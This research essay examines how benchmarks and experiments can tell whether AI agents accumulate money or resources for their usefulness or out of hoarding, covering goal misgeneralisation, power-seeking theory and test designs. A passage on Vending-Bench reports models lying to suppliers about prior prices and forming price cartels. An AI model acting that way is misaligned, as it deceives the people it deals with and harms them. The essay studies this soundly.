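An agent that knows the end date should respond to each rule differently. Under the first rule, it can keep its shelves full to the last day without lowering its score, provided the goods arrive. Under the second, it should sell everything and empty the coin box. The software company should run down its customer relationships, and the factory should finish and ship what it has started, even if payment will come too late. All four agents could be equally skilled and obedient, but an observer who looked only at their final holdings would think they had very different characters.

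### Comparing scores

Models have certainly improved, but the sevenfold difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $2,218 and GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 doesn't measure by how much. The first figure includes stock and comes from runs of 2,000 messages, while the second includes only money and comes after a full year with more difficult suppliers. Counting stock or leaving it out can even reverse the order of two runs by the same model. Sonnet's run with the growing storeroom had its highest net worth, but a different run ended with the most cash.

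An evaluator could recalculate the old scores under the new rule using each run's final cash, takings in the machine and stock. But the agents placed their orders under the old rule, and might have ordered less if they had been told that only money counted. Their recalculated scores may therefore understate what they could have earned.

Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench both count final cash, but they rank Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 in opposite orders. On Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.7 averages $10,937, while Chen and colleagues cite a figure of about $5,700 for Fable 5. On CEO-Bench, Fable 5 turned $1 million into $12.6 million, while Opus 4.7 finished with $70,620. Chen and colleagues point out that the tasks reward different skills, because an agent running a vending machine can build up profits fairly steadily once it has found good suppliers, while one running CEO-Bench's software company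 has to spend heavily long before the returns arrive.

The Vending-Bench 2 figures are averages, while the CEO-Bench figures are the best of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two CEO-Bench runs, so averaging all three, with the bankruptcies counted as zero, would cut its score from $11.3 million to about $3.8 million.

Wodecki and colleagues recommend comparing agents by their profits in the same simulated world, with the same information. They also want evaluators to report deliveries alongside profit, because the two measure different things. It would help to publish the cash, stock and unpaid bills left at the end as separate figures, so that readers could value them by whichever rule suits their purpose.

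### Ability and motive

Backlund and Petersson designed the first Vending-Bench with safety in mind. They describe it as a test of a model's ability to acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios. The scores are good evidence about that ability, because a model that ends a simulated year with $15,000 has found suppliers, negotiated prices and kept a business going over thousands of messages.

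A high balance in a business simulation is not evidence that a model has an independent drive to acquire money. Andon Labs instructs the agent in Vending-Bench 2 to maximise its profits and its bank balance, and scores it on money. A model that wanted money for its own sake would try to do that, but so would a model that cared only about following instructions, so the balance can't be used to tell them apart.

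A low score doesn't rule out that an agent was trying to gather money either, because it can try hard and fail. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly believed its orders had already arrived, couldn't stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

Leftover stock would be a little more informative. If only money counts, an agent with a full storeroom on the last day has lowered its own score. It may have been buying for some reason other than the score, or it may just have planned badly, as Sonnet did when it reordered products it already had in storage. An evaluator would have to rule out incompetence before inferring anything about the agent's goals.

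How models get the money is a separate matter. Andon Labs' June 2026 post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes earlier Claude models as deceptive and "power-seeking". The September results contain many examples of misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in the competitive version, where several agents run machines at the same location.

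This conduct is worrying because it shows how far a model will go to achieve an assigned goal. But cheaper supplies and higher prices both increase the bank balance, so an agent has a reason to lie or collude even if it isn't seeking power for its own sake. A model's earnings are also a poor guide to its behavior. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

In the June post, Andon Labs attributes bad behaviour to training environments that reward it. If that is right, rewards in training may have taught a model to acquire resources before the simulated year began. Those rewards are not part of the benchmark's scoring rule.

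## Can an agent keep gathering things that were never rewarded?

Agents in business benchmarks gather money because they are instructed to and scored on it. Two experiments from 2022 are harder to explain. In each, researchers trained an agent in a game where one kind of object never earned any reward, during the episode or at its end. The agent kept collecting that object after it had stopped being useful.

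Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent meets a situation unlike its training, keeps its skills, and uses them to pursue something other than what its reward was for. For example, a delivery robot in an unfamiliar place might walk smoothly to the wrong house. If it fell over instead, it would have lost a skill, which is a different failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the matching task well without further training. This definition covers only behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to represent the goal internally or want it.

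### More keys than chests

The first experiment, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), used a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest earns reward. The agent sees the maze as an image, with the keys it is carrying drawn in the top right corner.

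The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so in a maze with ten keys and five chests, for example, five keys were useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it headed for the pictures of keys in the corner and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, leaving chests unopened.

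Surplus keys earn the agent nothing, and collecting them slightly reduces its return. The discount factor was 0.999, so a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of the next chest by about 5%. The agent loses much more if it runs out of time.

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn than the real task because the agent picks up keys more often than it earns reward. The agent also had no reason to learn when to stop, because the training mazes always had a chest for the next key and it lost little or no reward by fetching every key.

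In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the first report of the result, a reader called adamShimi suggested a milder reading, that the agent might be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. That would be the right task done in a wasteful order. Neither report gives the number of surplus keys the agent typically carried or how often it went on to open every chest, so the choice between the two descriptions depends mostly on a few striking episodes.

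### Shields after the monsters have gone

In the second experiment, Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues varied the length of the training episodes. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and running into a monster without a shield gives a reward of −1. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields, which never earn reward. The best plan is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

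The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each training length, they trained ten agents from different random seeds, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight through 100 test episodes each. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones. Once the monsters were gone, the 100-step and 200-step agents picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, which walks over some by accident.

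The reason is that monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so an agent that prefers shields only when monsters are around makes nearly the same choices, and earns nearly the same reward, as one that always prefers shields. After step 25, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, and the two rules lead to different choices. Agents in 100-step training regularly reach this stage and get fewer apples if they keep fetching shields, while agents in 25-step training hardly ever reach it. In the long tests, the 25-step agents' behaviour fell between the two rules. They ate some apples, but fewer than they could have.

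Short episodes normally discourage accumulation, but here training on short episodes encouraged it in a longer test. Bootstrapping at the cut-off would probably not have prevented this. An agent that bootstraps at step 25 learns that the game continues, but it estimates the rest of the game from states it has visited. Nearly all of those contain monsters, so it would learn to prepare for endless monster attacks.

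These results show that the effect can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. One of the researchers recalls in *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the same work, that Monster Gridworld needed a good deal of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster.

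In another example, which needed much less work, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Gopher had no reinforcement learning for this task. It gathered information rather than objects, but the pattern is the same, because asking was useful in every worked example and the model never saw a case where it should skip the question.

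### How many useless keys must training include?

If agents over-collect keys because training never shows them a useless one, the obvious remedy is to include some. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many mazes with useless keys an agent needs. They rebuilt Keys and Chests as a smaller game in which a mouse has at most 128 steps. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. Key-rich levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and in these, chasing keys and chasing chests usually lead to different behaviour. They varied the share of key-rich levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no key-rich levels and with only key-rich levels.

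Their theory explains why a small share of key-rich levels may not be enough. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are key-rich. An agent that is perfect on the ordinary levels but fails on the key-rich ones scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average. Training never finds a perfect policy, so it may well stop at one like this.

The alternative is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The shortfall on a level θ is the agent's *regret*:

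$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here V is the expected return on that level, and the maximum is over all policies. An agent that ignores chests has high regret on key-rich levels, however rare those levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

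They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation draws levels at random from a fixed mix. This is the standard approach.
- Prioritised level replay draws levels from the same mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a store, and trains the agent on them.
- ACCEL does this too, but also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits moved walls, keys and chests without changing how many keys and chests there were.

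The last two methods need to know the best possible return on each level. The researchers tried using the highest return the agent had ever achieved on that level. They also tried calculating the true maximum by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests, which is feasible only in a game this simple.

The main measure was average return on 256 key-rich test levels. Low return could also mean an agent was lost, so the researchers recorded how many keys the mouse carried on average. These levels have only three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting too many. Agents with low returns tended to carry more keys, which suggests that they were still competent and were spending their time on keys.

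With domain randomisation, the problem persisted until about 10% of the training levels were key-rich. ACCEL with the exact maximum avoided it at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But with the estimated maximum, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. Key-rich levels have few chests, so an agent rarely achieves a high return on one by luck. Suppose the mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although it is missing two chests. ACCEL then discards the level, even though levels like it are the most useful for training.

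The 10% threshold is specific to this game. In another game, where the agent had to reach a coin, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Training only on key-rich levels isn't a solution, since agents trained that way did worse when keys were scarce.

None of the methods can select levels that don't exist. When the training mix contained no key-rich levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could swap the numbers of keys and chests. A designer who allows that edit has already guessed that the ratio matters. In a shop simulation with hundreds of products, it would be much harder to guess which products never went unsold in training.

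### Money that no score rewards

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, September 2026) looked at something similar in language-model agents. It put 100 agents in a simulated town based on part of Pokhara, Nepal, where they earn wages, buy food and run businesses. The simulation has no criterion of success. In each of nine runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents after 24 simulated hours. When the run ended 311 hours later, those agents still held 96.7% of the money.

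The agents who received the grant spent an average of 2,096 rupees on purchases afterward, compared with 1,896 for those who received nothing. The 200-rupee difference is 4% of the grant and could easily be due to chance. Regmi and colleagues compare this with human households, which typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, and describe the agents as savers.

Agents can finish an episode with plenty of unspent money even if it doesn't count toward any score. But this is weaker evidence of hoarding than the surplus keys, because keeping money takes no effort, whereas the maze agent had to walk to each key. The agents may also have had little reason to spend more. Food is the only purchase the researchers name among the economic actions, and agents without a grant bought nearly as much of it as those with one. Thirteen days is a short time to spend a windfall, and an agent that expects life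 in the town to continue has good reason to save.

The result may also depend on the model. All the grant runs used Qwen3.8-27B. When Regmi and colleagues ran the town without grants on a different model, gpt-oss-20b, median wealth was 23% lower.

### A preference, a habit or a bad estimate?

At least three things could explain why the maze agent collects surplus keys. It may have learned a preference for keys, in which case it will find new ways to get them and give up other things for them. It may have a habit of heading for any key it sees, whatever the result. Or it may be pursuing chests and overestimating how much keys will help, because in training each extra key always let it open another chest. A shop agent would make the same kind of error if it stocked a four-hundredth umbrella, wrongly expecting to sell it.

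Researchers could help identify a habit by putting the surplus keys at the end of longer and longer detours. An agent that takes the length of the detour into account should at some point leave the keys, while one acting from habit should keep fetching them. This would not separate a preference for keys from an overestimate of their value, since an agent with either could still take the detour into account. To separate those two, researchers could remove all the chests and see whether the agent's value estimate still rises with each key it picks up. If it does, the agent expects reward that can't come. If the estimate stays flat and the agent collects keys anyway, overestimation doesn't explain why it collects them.

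If an agent chooses actions by comparing value estimates, researchers could test this even more directly by correcting the estimates, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the agent stops collecting. This wouldn't work on the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, whose networks have one output that picks the next action and another that estimates value. The estimate guides learning, but as jbkjr and Langosco point out, the agent doesn't use it directly to choose actions.

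An agent's value estimate and its actions can disagree. In the coin game, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. A poor value estimate may therefore help explain how an agent learned to collect keys, but not why it picks up the next one.

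In some episodes, the agent chased the pictures of keys it already had. Habit could explain this, but so could a real preference for keys, if the agent mistook the pictures for keys in the maze. The network had no memory of earlier images, so it couldn't notice that it had been trying for a hundred steps without success.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to what the agent sees. They tried it on artificial paths in a small grid. The test gave paths that led reliably to the wrong place a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and paths that wandered until they hit a memorised route a probability of 0.07. But the fixed rules in this test could react only to the square directly ahead, so a more elaborate habit, such as taking the shortest path to the nearest key,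 could easily be mistaken for the pursuit of a goal. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

More recent work gives some support to the idea of a preference. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, with only one object in each training maze, then tested each agent in mazes that held two. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, then used the scores to predict the rest of its choices. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of pairs. A preference would explain such consistent choices, but a habit of approaching crosses before rings could also produce them. The agents had also earned reward for reaching objects with some of these features, whereas keys were never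 rewarded.

Brown and Young's second result matters more for end-of-episode credit. They trained most of the agents in two stages, with a different target object in each. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of the first target, even when the second target didn't share them. If the same is true of stock, an agent that earned a salvage value for it early in training might keep accumulating it after the designer had set that value to zero.

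Removing end-of-episode credit therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent seeks resources only for their use. It removes one reason to hold them at the end, but the agent's behaviour also depends on what its training rewarded earlier and on whether it ever had resources it couldn't use. For example, a shop agent trained only in rainy months has never seen an umbrella go unsold. If it is then tested in a drought with no credit for leftovers, it may still restock umbrellas every morning. To find out why, an experimenter would have to vary the agent's training as well as the scoring rule.

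## How can a test tell useful accumulation from rewarded hoarding?

To establish that an agent gathers a resource as a means, a test has to show that the agent gathers it because of what the resource enables, and stops when the resource enables nothing. A large stockpile doesn't show either, because the agent could also have built it to earn reward for leftover resources or because it values the stockpile for its own sake.

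### Three formal accounts

Mathematical accounts of instrumental value differ in how they treat a direct reward for holding resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) leaves such a reward out. In its model, the world consists of separate regions, and an agent spends resources to act in them. The agent's utility depends only on the final state of each region, so resources left over at the end add nothing to it.

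An agent is *indifferent* to a region if the region's final state doesn't affect the agent's utility. Its only reason to act there is then to get resources it can use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if taking those resources yields at least as many as it uses, and having them makes a better result possible elsewhere, every best plan takes some of them. This remains true if the region's final state matters slightly to the agent, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

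Their example is a world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible. Suppose it is indifferent to a region of ten bits, and three bits elsewhere are still 0. It needs to burn only three of the ten, but burning the other seven makes no difference, so burning all ten is also optimal. If leftover energy earns any reward, however small, burning all ten becomes the only optimal plan. With a small penalty for each bit burned, the agent should burn exactly three. So when gathering has no penalty, a surplus is very weak evidence of why an agent gathered it.

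Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how useful a state is across many possible goals. They define

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent with that reward function could expect from state s. The fraction in front converts this total into a per-step average. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

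The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't affect that reward. Credit for holdings usually comes later, so the subtraction doesn't remove it until the agent is in the final state and receiving it. Suppose an agent owns an idle machine one step before the end, and every reward function in the distribution gives a reward of 11 for the machine in the final state. At γ = 0.9, the credit adds 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 × 11 = 1.1 to the agent's power, although the machine can't do anything.

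To make POWER measure usefulness alone, a researcher would have to leave credit for leftover resources out of the reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that the measure depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. For example, if the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

The last of the three accounts uses cause-and-effect diagrams. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it could change its utility by influencing that variable, with the decision's other effects held fixed. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to utility.

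In the workshop, the decision to buy affects the number of machines, which affects output, which affects the score. If leftover machines earn credit, a second arrow goes directly from the number of machines to the score. Either path satisfies the criterion, so a useful machine without credit meets it, as does an idle machine with credit. Only a machine that is both idle and uncredited fails. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of incentives, so the criterion can't distinguish a credit of 0.01 from a credit of 11.

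### Separating the two paths

*Path-specific effects* can separate use from credit. A path-specific effect is the part of a decision's influence that travels along chosen arrows, while everything on the other arrows stays as it would be under a default decision. Suppose the default is not buying, four periods remain and the credit is 11. Buying a machine that costs 10 and yields 3 per period then adds 12 to the score through output and 11 through credit, and subtracts 10 through the price. If the machine is idle, the output effect is zero and the other two are unchanged.

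Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, warn that experiments alone generally can't identify path-specific effects over more than one time step. The difficulty arises when a variable, such as the number of machines, feeds both a path the researcher wants to count and one the researcher wants to exclude. To isolate the effect through output, the agent would have to own the machine for calculating output but not for calculating credit.

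A simulator can approximate this test, which would be impossible in a real workshop. The experimenter can run the same episode with and without the purchase, using the same random events, and combine the output from one run with the credit from the other.

Farquhar and colleagues used path-specific effects to train agents that have no incentive to control some part of their world. In one task, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent trained to ignore rewards that come from moving the person takes the long path, but it uses the short one if the person ends up in the river by accident.

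A workshop agent trained in the same way to ignore rewards from changing the number of machines should use any machine it already has but never buy one. Researchers could use such an agent to measure how much stock builds up without any incentive to gather it, which may not be zero. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a simulated system recommended articles to users, who became more interested in whatever it showed them. Users' tastes drifted somewhat even when the system chose at random. Removing the incentive reduced the drift but didn't stop it.

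A path-specific effect describes what the environment rewards. To learn which reward a particular agent responds to, an experimenter has to change the paths one at a time and watch what the agent does.

### A crossed experiment

For the machine that costs 10, the experimenter can set the yield to 3 or 0 and, independently, the credit to 0, 5 or 11. The table below shows how an agent that maximises its score and has enough cash would behave. The last row adds a credit of 27, which is the machine's value if work continued indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9.

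| Credit per machine | Yield of 3 | Yield of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys with four or more periods left | Never buys |
| 5 | Buys with two or more periods left | Never buys |
| 11 | Always buys | Always buys |
| 27 | Always buys | Always buys |

At credits of 0 and 5, the agent's purchases depend on whether the machine is useful. At a credit of 11, an agent would buy at every opportunity whether it understood what machines do, had only read the scoring rule, or wanted machines for their own sake.

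A credit of 27 fails too, even though it is accurate for a useful machine in an open-ended task. If the experimenter sets the yield to 0 and leaves the credit at 27, the agent keeps buying. If the experimenter recalculates the credit, it falls to 0 and the agent stops. Stopping doesn't show that the agent was responding to usefulness, because the credit and the usefulness changed together, and an agent that responded only to credit would also have stopped.

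The test therefore stays informative as long as the credit is lower than the cost of acquiring the resource. The agent's choice depends on the gap between the two, so at a credit of 11, raising the price to 20 restores the test. The agent will again buy a useful machine only with four or more periods left, and will never buy an idle one. In a simulation where agents bargain, the credit has to be below the lowest price they could negotiate. If a supplier agrees to sell for 4, a credit of 5 makes an idle machine profitable.

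When the credit is too high, the timing of purchases can also help distinguish useful accumulation from hoarding. If machines cost money to store, an agent should still buy useful ones early and idle ones only at the last step. An experimenter who records only the final number of machines would miss this difference.

A test with a moderate credit can detect a weaker preference for machines than a test with no credit. Suppose an agent values each machine for its own sake by an amount v, in addition to its score. It will buy an idle machine if the credit plus v is more than 10. With no credit, the test detects this preference only if v is above 10, but with a credit of 5 it detects any v above 5. A credit of 9.9 would in theory reveal a tiny preference, but buying an idle machine would then lower the agent's score by only 0.1, and a trained agent could easily make a mistake that small without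 wanting machines at all.

Earlier experiments changed either how useful a resource was or how much credit it earned, but not both. Langosco and colleagues changed how useful the keys in their mazes were, but never gave credit for keys. Wodecki and colleagues changed the credit for computer chips in a single planning problem, but kept the demand for monitors fixed.

An agent that learns by trial and error also needs to experience both yields in training and to be able to observe which one applies. If every machine it has owned produced something, a test with idle machines mainly measures how it handles an unfamiliar situation, as with the surplus keys. Training a separate agent for each of the six conditions avoids this problem, but the experimenter is then comparing different agents. A language-model agent needs no further training, since the experimenter can state the yield and the credit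 in its instructions. The result then depends on whether the model takes account of these statements and treats them as true.

### Guaranteeing what the agent wants

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a different way to infer an agent's reasons from its behaviour. In their basic definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good as the one it chose, provided that outcome were guaranteed under the other action too. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

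For the machine, the experimenter could pay the agent the machine's income whether or not it buys one, or do the same with the credit. An agent that maximises its score would respond like this when the machine yields 3:

| Credit | Periods left | Income guaranteed | Credit guaranteed | Both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Stops buying | Keeps buying | Stops buying |
| 5 | 2 | Stops buying | Stops buying | Stops buying |
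| 11 | 4 | Keeps buying | Keeps buying | Stops buying |

With four periods left and a credit of 5, the income of 12 alone justifies paying 10, but the credit alone does not. With two periods left, the income is only 6, so the agent needs both the income and the credit of 5 to justify buying. With four periods left and a credit of 11, either alone is enough, so removing only one doesn't change the agent's decision. Ward and colleagues cover this last case with a refined definition based on the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's motive if all of them were guaranteed.

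This method works even when the credit exceeds the purchase cost. If an agent keeps buying when it would receive both the income and the credit without doing so, it must be buying out of habit or for some other reason.

Ward and colleagues applied the idea to the game in which agents learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, it continued to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

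The behavioural test has been proved to give the right answer for an agent that responds optimally to every change and never switches between equally good policies. Few trained agents meet that standard. An agent that has never received a guaranteed payment may overlook one and keep buying machines.

Changing a language model's prompt can have effects the experimenter didn't intend. Ward and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, their definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to the danger. Similarly, a model might stop buying machines because an unusual offer of free income made it suspect a test.

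### An unpredictable ending

A designer can make late purchases sensible without any credit by making the ending unpredictable. Suppose the workshop has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each period. The first payment of 3 arrives with probability 0.9, the second with 0.81, and so on, which makes the expected income from a machine 27. This equals the accurate credit, but the agent gets it only by using the machine. If the yield falls to 0, so does the machine's value, and the agent has no reason to buy. The agent also has no known last period to plan for. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that an infinite planning horizon is reasonable when the final period is unknown, and that such problems have a best policy that doesn't change over time.

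The drawback is noise. A machine needs four payments to earn back its price, and the chance of receiving four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so about one purchase in three loses money even though buying was the right choice. The income from a machine has a standard deviation of about 28, which is larger than its average, so an experimenter needs many runs to compare scores. A cautious agent might also refuse a purchase that is profitable on average, and this would look like a lack of interest in resources.

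Runs must also be long enough on average for investments to pay off. With a 0.9 chance of continuing after each period, a run lasts ten periods on average, which is too short for an investment that takes thirty periods to pay off. Raising the chance to 0.99 gives an average of 100 periods, but about one run in a hundred will last more than 458. If the designer sets a maximum length to save computing time, the agent again has a known deadline, though it will rarely reach it.

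The training code has to match the design. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) advises checking that discounting suits the task, and here the random ending already acts as a discount factor. If the learning algorithm applies a further factor of 0.9, each payment counts for 0.81 times the one before, and the machine is worth only about 12.8. The code must also treat the random ending as a termination. If the code treats the ending as a truncation and bootstraps, the agent gets credit for its leftovers.

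### Measuring only the early part

An experimenter can instead run a long episode and examine only the early decisions, assuming the ending is too far away to affect them. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, show how to check this assumption for batteries and other energy stores. They call a planning period a *forecast horizon* if it is long enough that nothing after it could change the best early decisions.

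Their check is to solve the planning problem once with the lowest final storage level the operator could reach and once with the highest. The planning period is a forecast horizon if and only if the two solutions can be made to have the same amount in storage at the end of the early part. The result covers every possible end value, because any credit for leftover energy would lead the operator to finish somewhere between the two extremes.

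Suppose an empty battery can hold one unit of energy, and the price is 20 now and 60 in the next period. If the plan covers only the present period, an operator who has to finish empty buys nothing and one who has to finish full buys a unit, so the end condition determines the decision. If the plan covers both periods, both operators buy now. The one who has to finish empty will sell at 60, and the one who has to finish full avoids paying 60 later. An evaluator could then interpret the purchase in the first period without knowing what leftover energy is worth.

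Real prices require much longer plans. Using Danish electricity prices from the last months of 2024, Prat and colleagues looked for the shortest planning period that would settle the first 24 hours of decisions. It was often more than 48 hours for a battery that took 12 hours to charge, and always well above that for batteries that took 56. The longest was 410 hours. An experimenter might therefore have to simulate more than two weeks to get one day of behaviour that the episode's ending can't explain.

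Sometimes the charge required at the end affects the first decision however long the episode lasts. Suppose a half-full battery loses 19% of its energy in a cycle of charging and discharging, and the price is 50 now and will always be between 40.5 and 50 afterwards. An operator who has to finish empty should sell now, since the price will never be higher. An operator who has to finish full should keep the energy, because replacing it would cost more than the sale brings in.

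*Optimising for the long game* (2025) gives a similar example, adapted from work by Bean and Smith, with two investments whose total costs keep overtaking each other. Without discounting, the cheaper investment keeps changing as the calculation is extended to later years. At a discount rate of 3%, it stops changing after about 17 years.

Prat and colleagues proved their result for energy stores with known future prices. An experimenter could try the same comparison on umbrellas, but the proof wouldn't cover them. The comparison fails for a machine that the agent can't sell or use up, because the agent can finish with no machines only by never buying one.

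The check also applies to optimal decisions, which a real agent may not make. An agent that places too much weight on the distant end of an episode could still hoard from the start. The score has to cover the whole episode, because if the agent learns that only the first day counts, that day becomes the episode and the original problem returns.

### Useless machines and useless tokens

The experimenter can also make a resource useless partway through an episode. Suppose an episode lasts 20 periods, the credit is 5, and the workshop loses its last customer in period 10. An agent that buys machines for their output should stop buying at once, although it would otherwise have had reason to continue until two periods before the end. This test compares an agent with itself under the same credit, so differences between agents don't affect the result.

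But an agent may stop buying in period 10 because it already has all the machines it needs, so the experimenter needs a matching run in which the customers stay. An agent that learns of the change only from its own sales may take several periods to realise that demand has gone, and its purchases in the meantime would look like hoarding. If it knows about the change in advance, it may stop buying before period 10.

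Another option is to add a token that costs 10, earns the same credit as a machine and produces nothing. At a credit of 5, an agent interested in output buys machines and ignores tokens. At 11, it buys both if it can afford them. If it has only enough cash for one, it should choose the machine whenever at least one period remains, because both earn the same credit but only the machine produces anything. Forcing the agent to choose is therefore informative at any credit, even 27.

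An agent that chooses the machine may want its output or may value machines for their own sake. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can swap the yields in half of the runs, so that the token produces 3 per period and the machine produces nothing. Only an agent that wants the output will switch to the token in those runs.

The objects' names can also affect a language model's choice, because "machine" sounds more useful than "token". Neutral names would reduce this effect. The forced choice can't rule out hoarding, because an agent that prefers useful objects when cash is short may still fill its storeroom with useless ones when it has cash to spare.

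### Does instrumental convergence predict behaviour?

These tests examine one agent in one environment, while arguments for instrumental convergence are meant to support more general predictions about agents whose goals nobody knows. Two recent papers reach different conclusions about how much the theory can predict.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by treating them as drawn at random, without favouring any outcome over another. In Tarsney's strongest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about everything it could from the other position and can also shift the probabilities of outcomes slightly in any direction. An agent with randomly drawn goals will then almost certainly choose the more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, money, energy and computing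 power could give an agent this kind of advantage.

But real options often can't be ranked in this way. Tarsney proves this with an example, given here for ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and would accept any other prefers the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of 11/12. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. We can't tell which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney expects the theory to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and less predictive in a world where many agents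 limit one another.

When an episode gives no credit for leftover money, having more of it at the last step gives the agent no further influence over any outcome it cares about, so the money isn't power in Tarsney's sense. Crediting leftover money makes it part of the outcome. An agent that collects it is then pursuing a goal the experimenter supplied, so its behaviour is no evidence about what agents with unknown goals would do.

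Thorstad is more sceptical. Among other things, Thorstad criticises the central theorem of Turner and colleagues, which holds, roughly, that keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions. They count reward functions by shuffling one function's rewards among the states. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. For example, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not lucky to have avoided the reverse preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit one.

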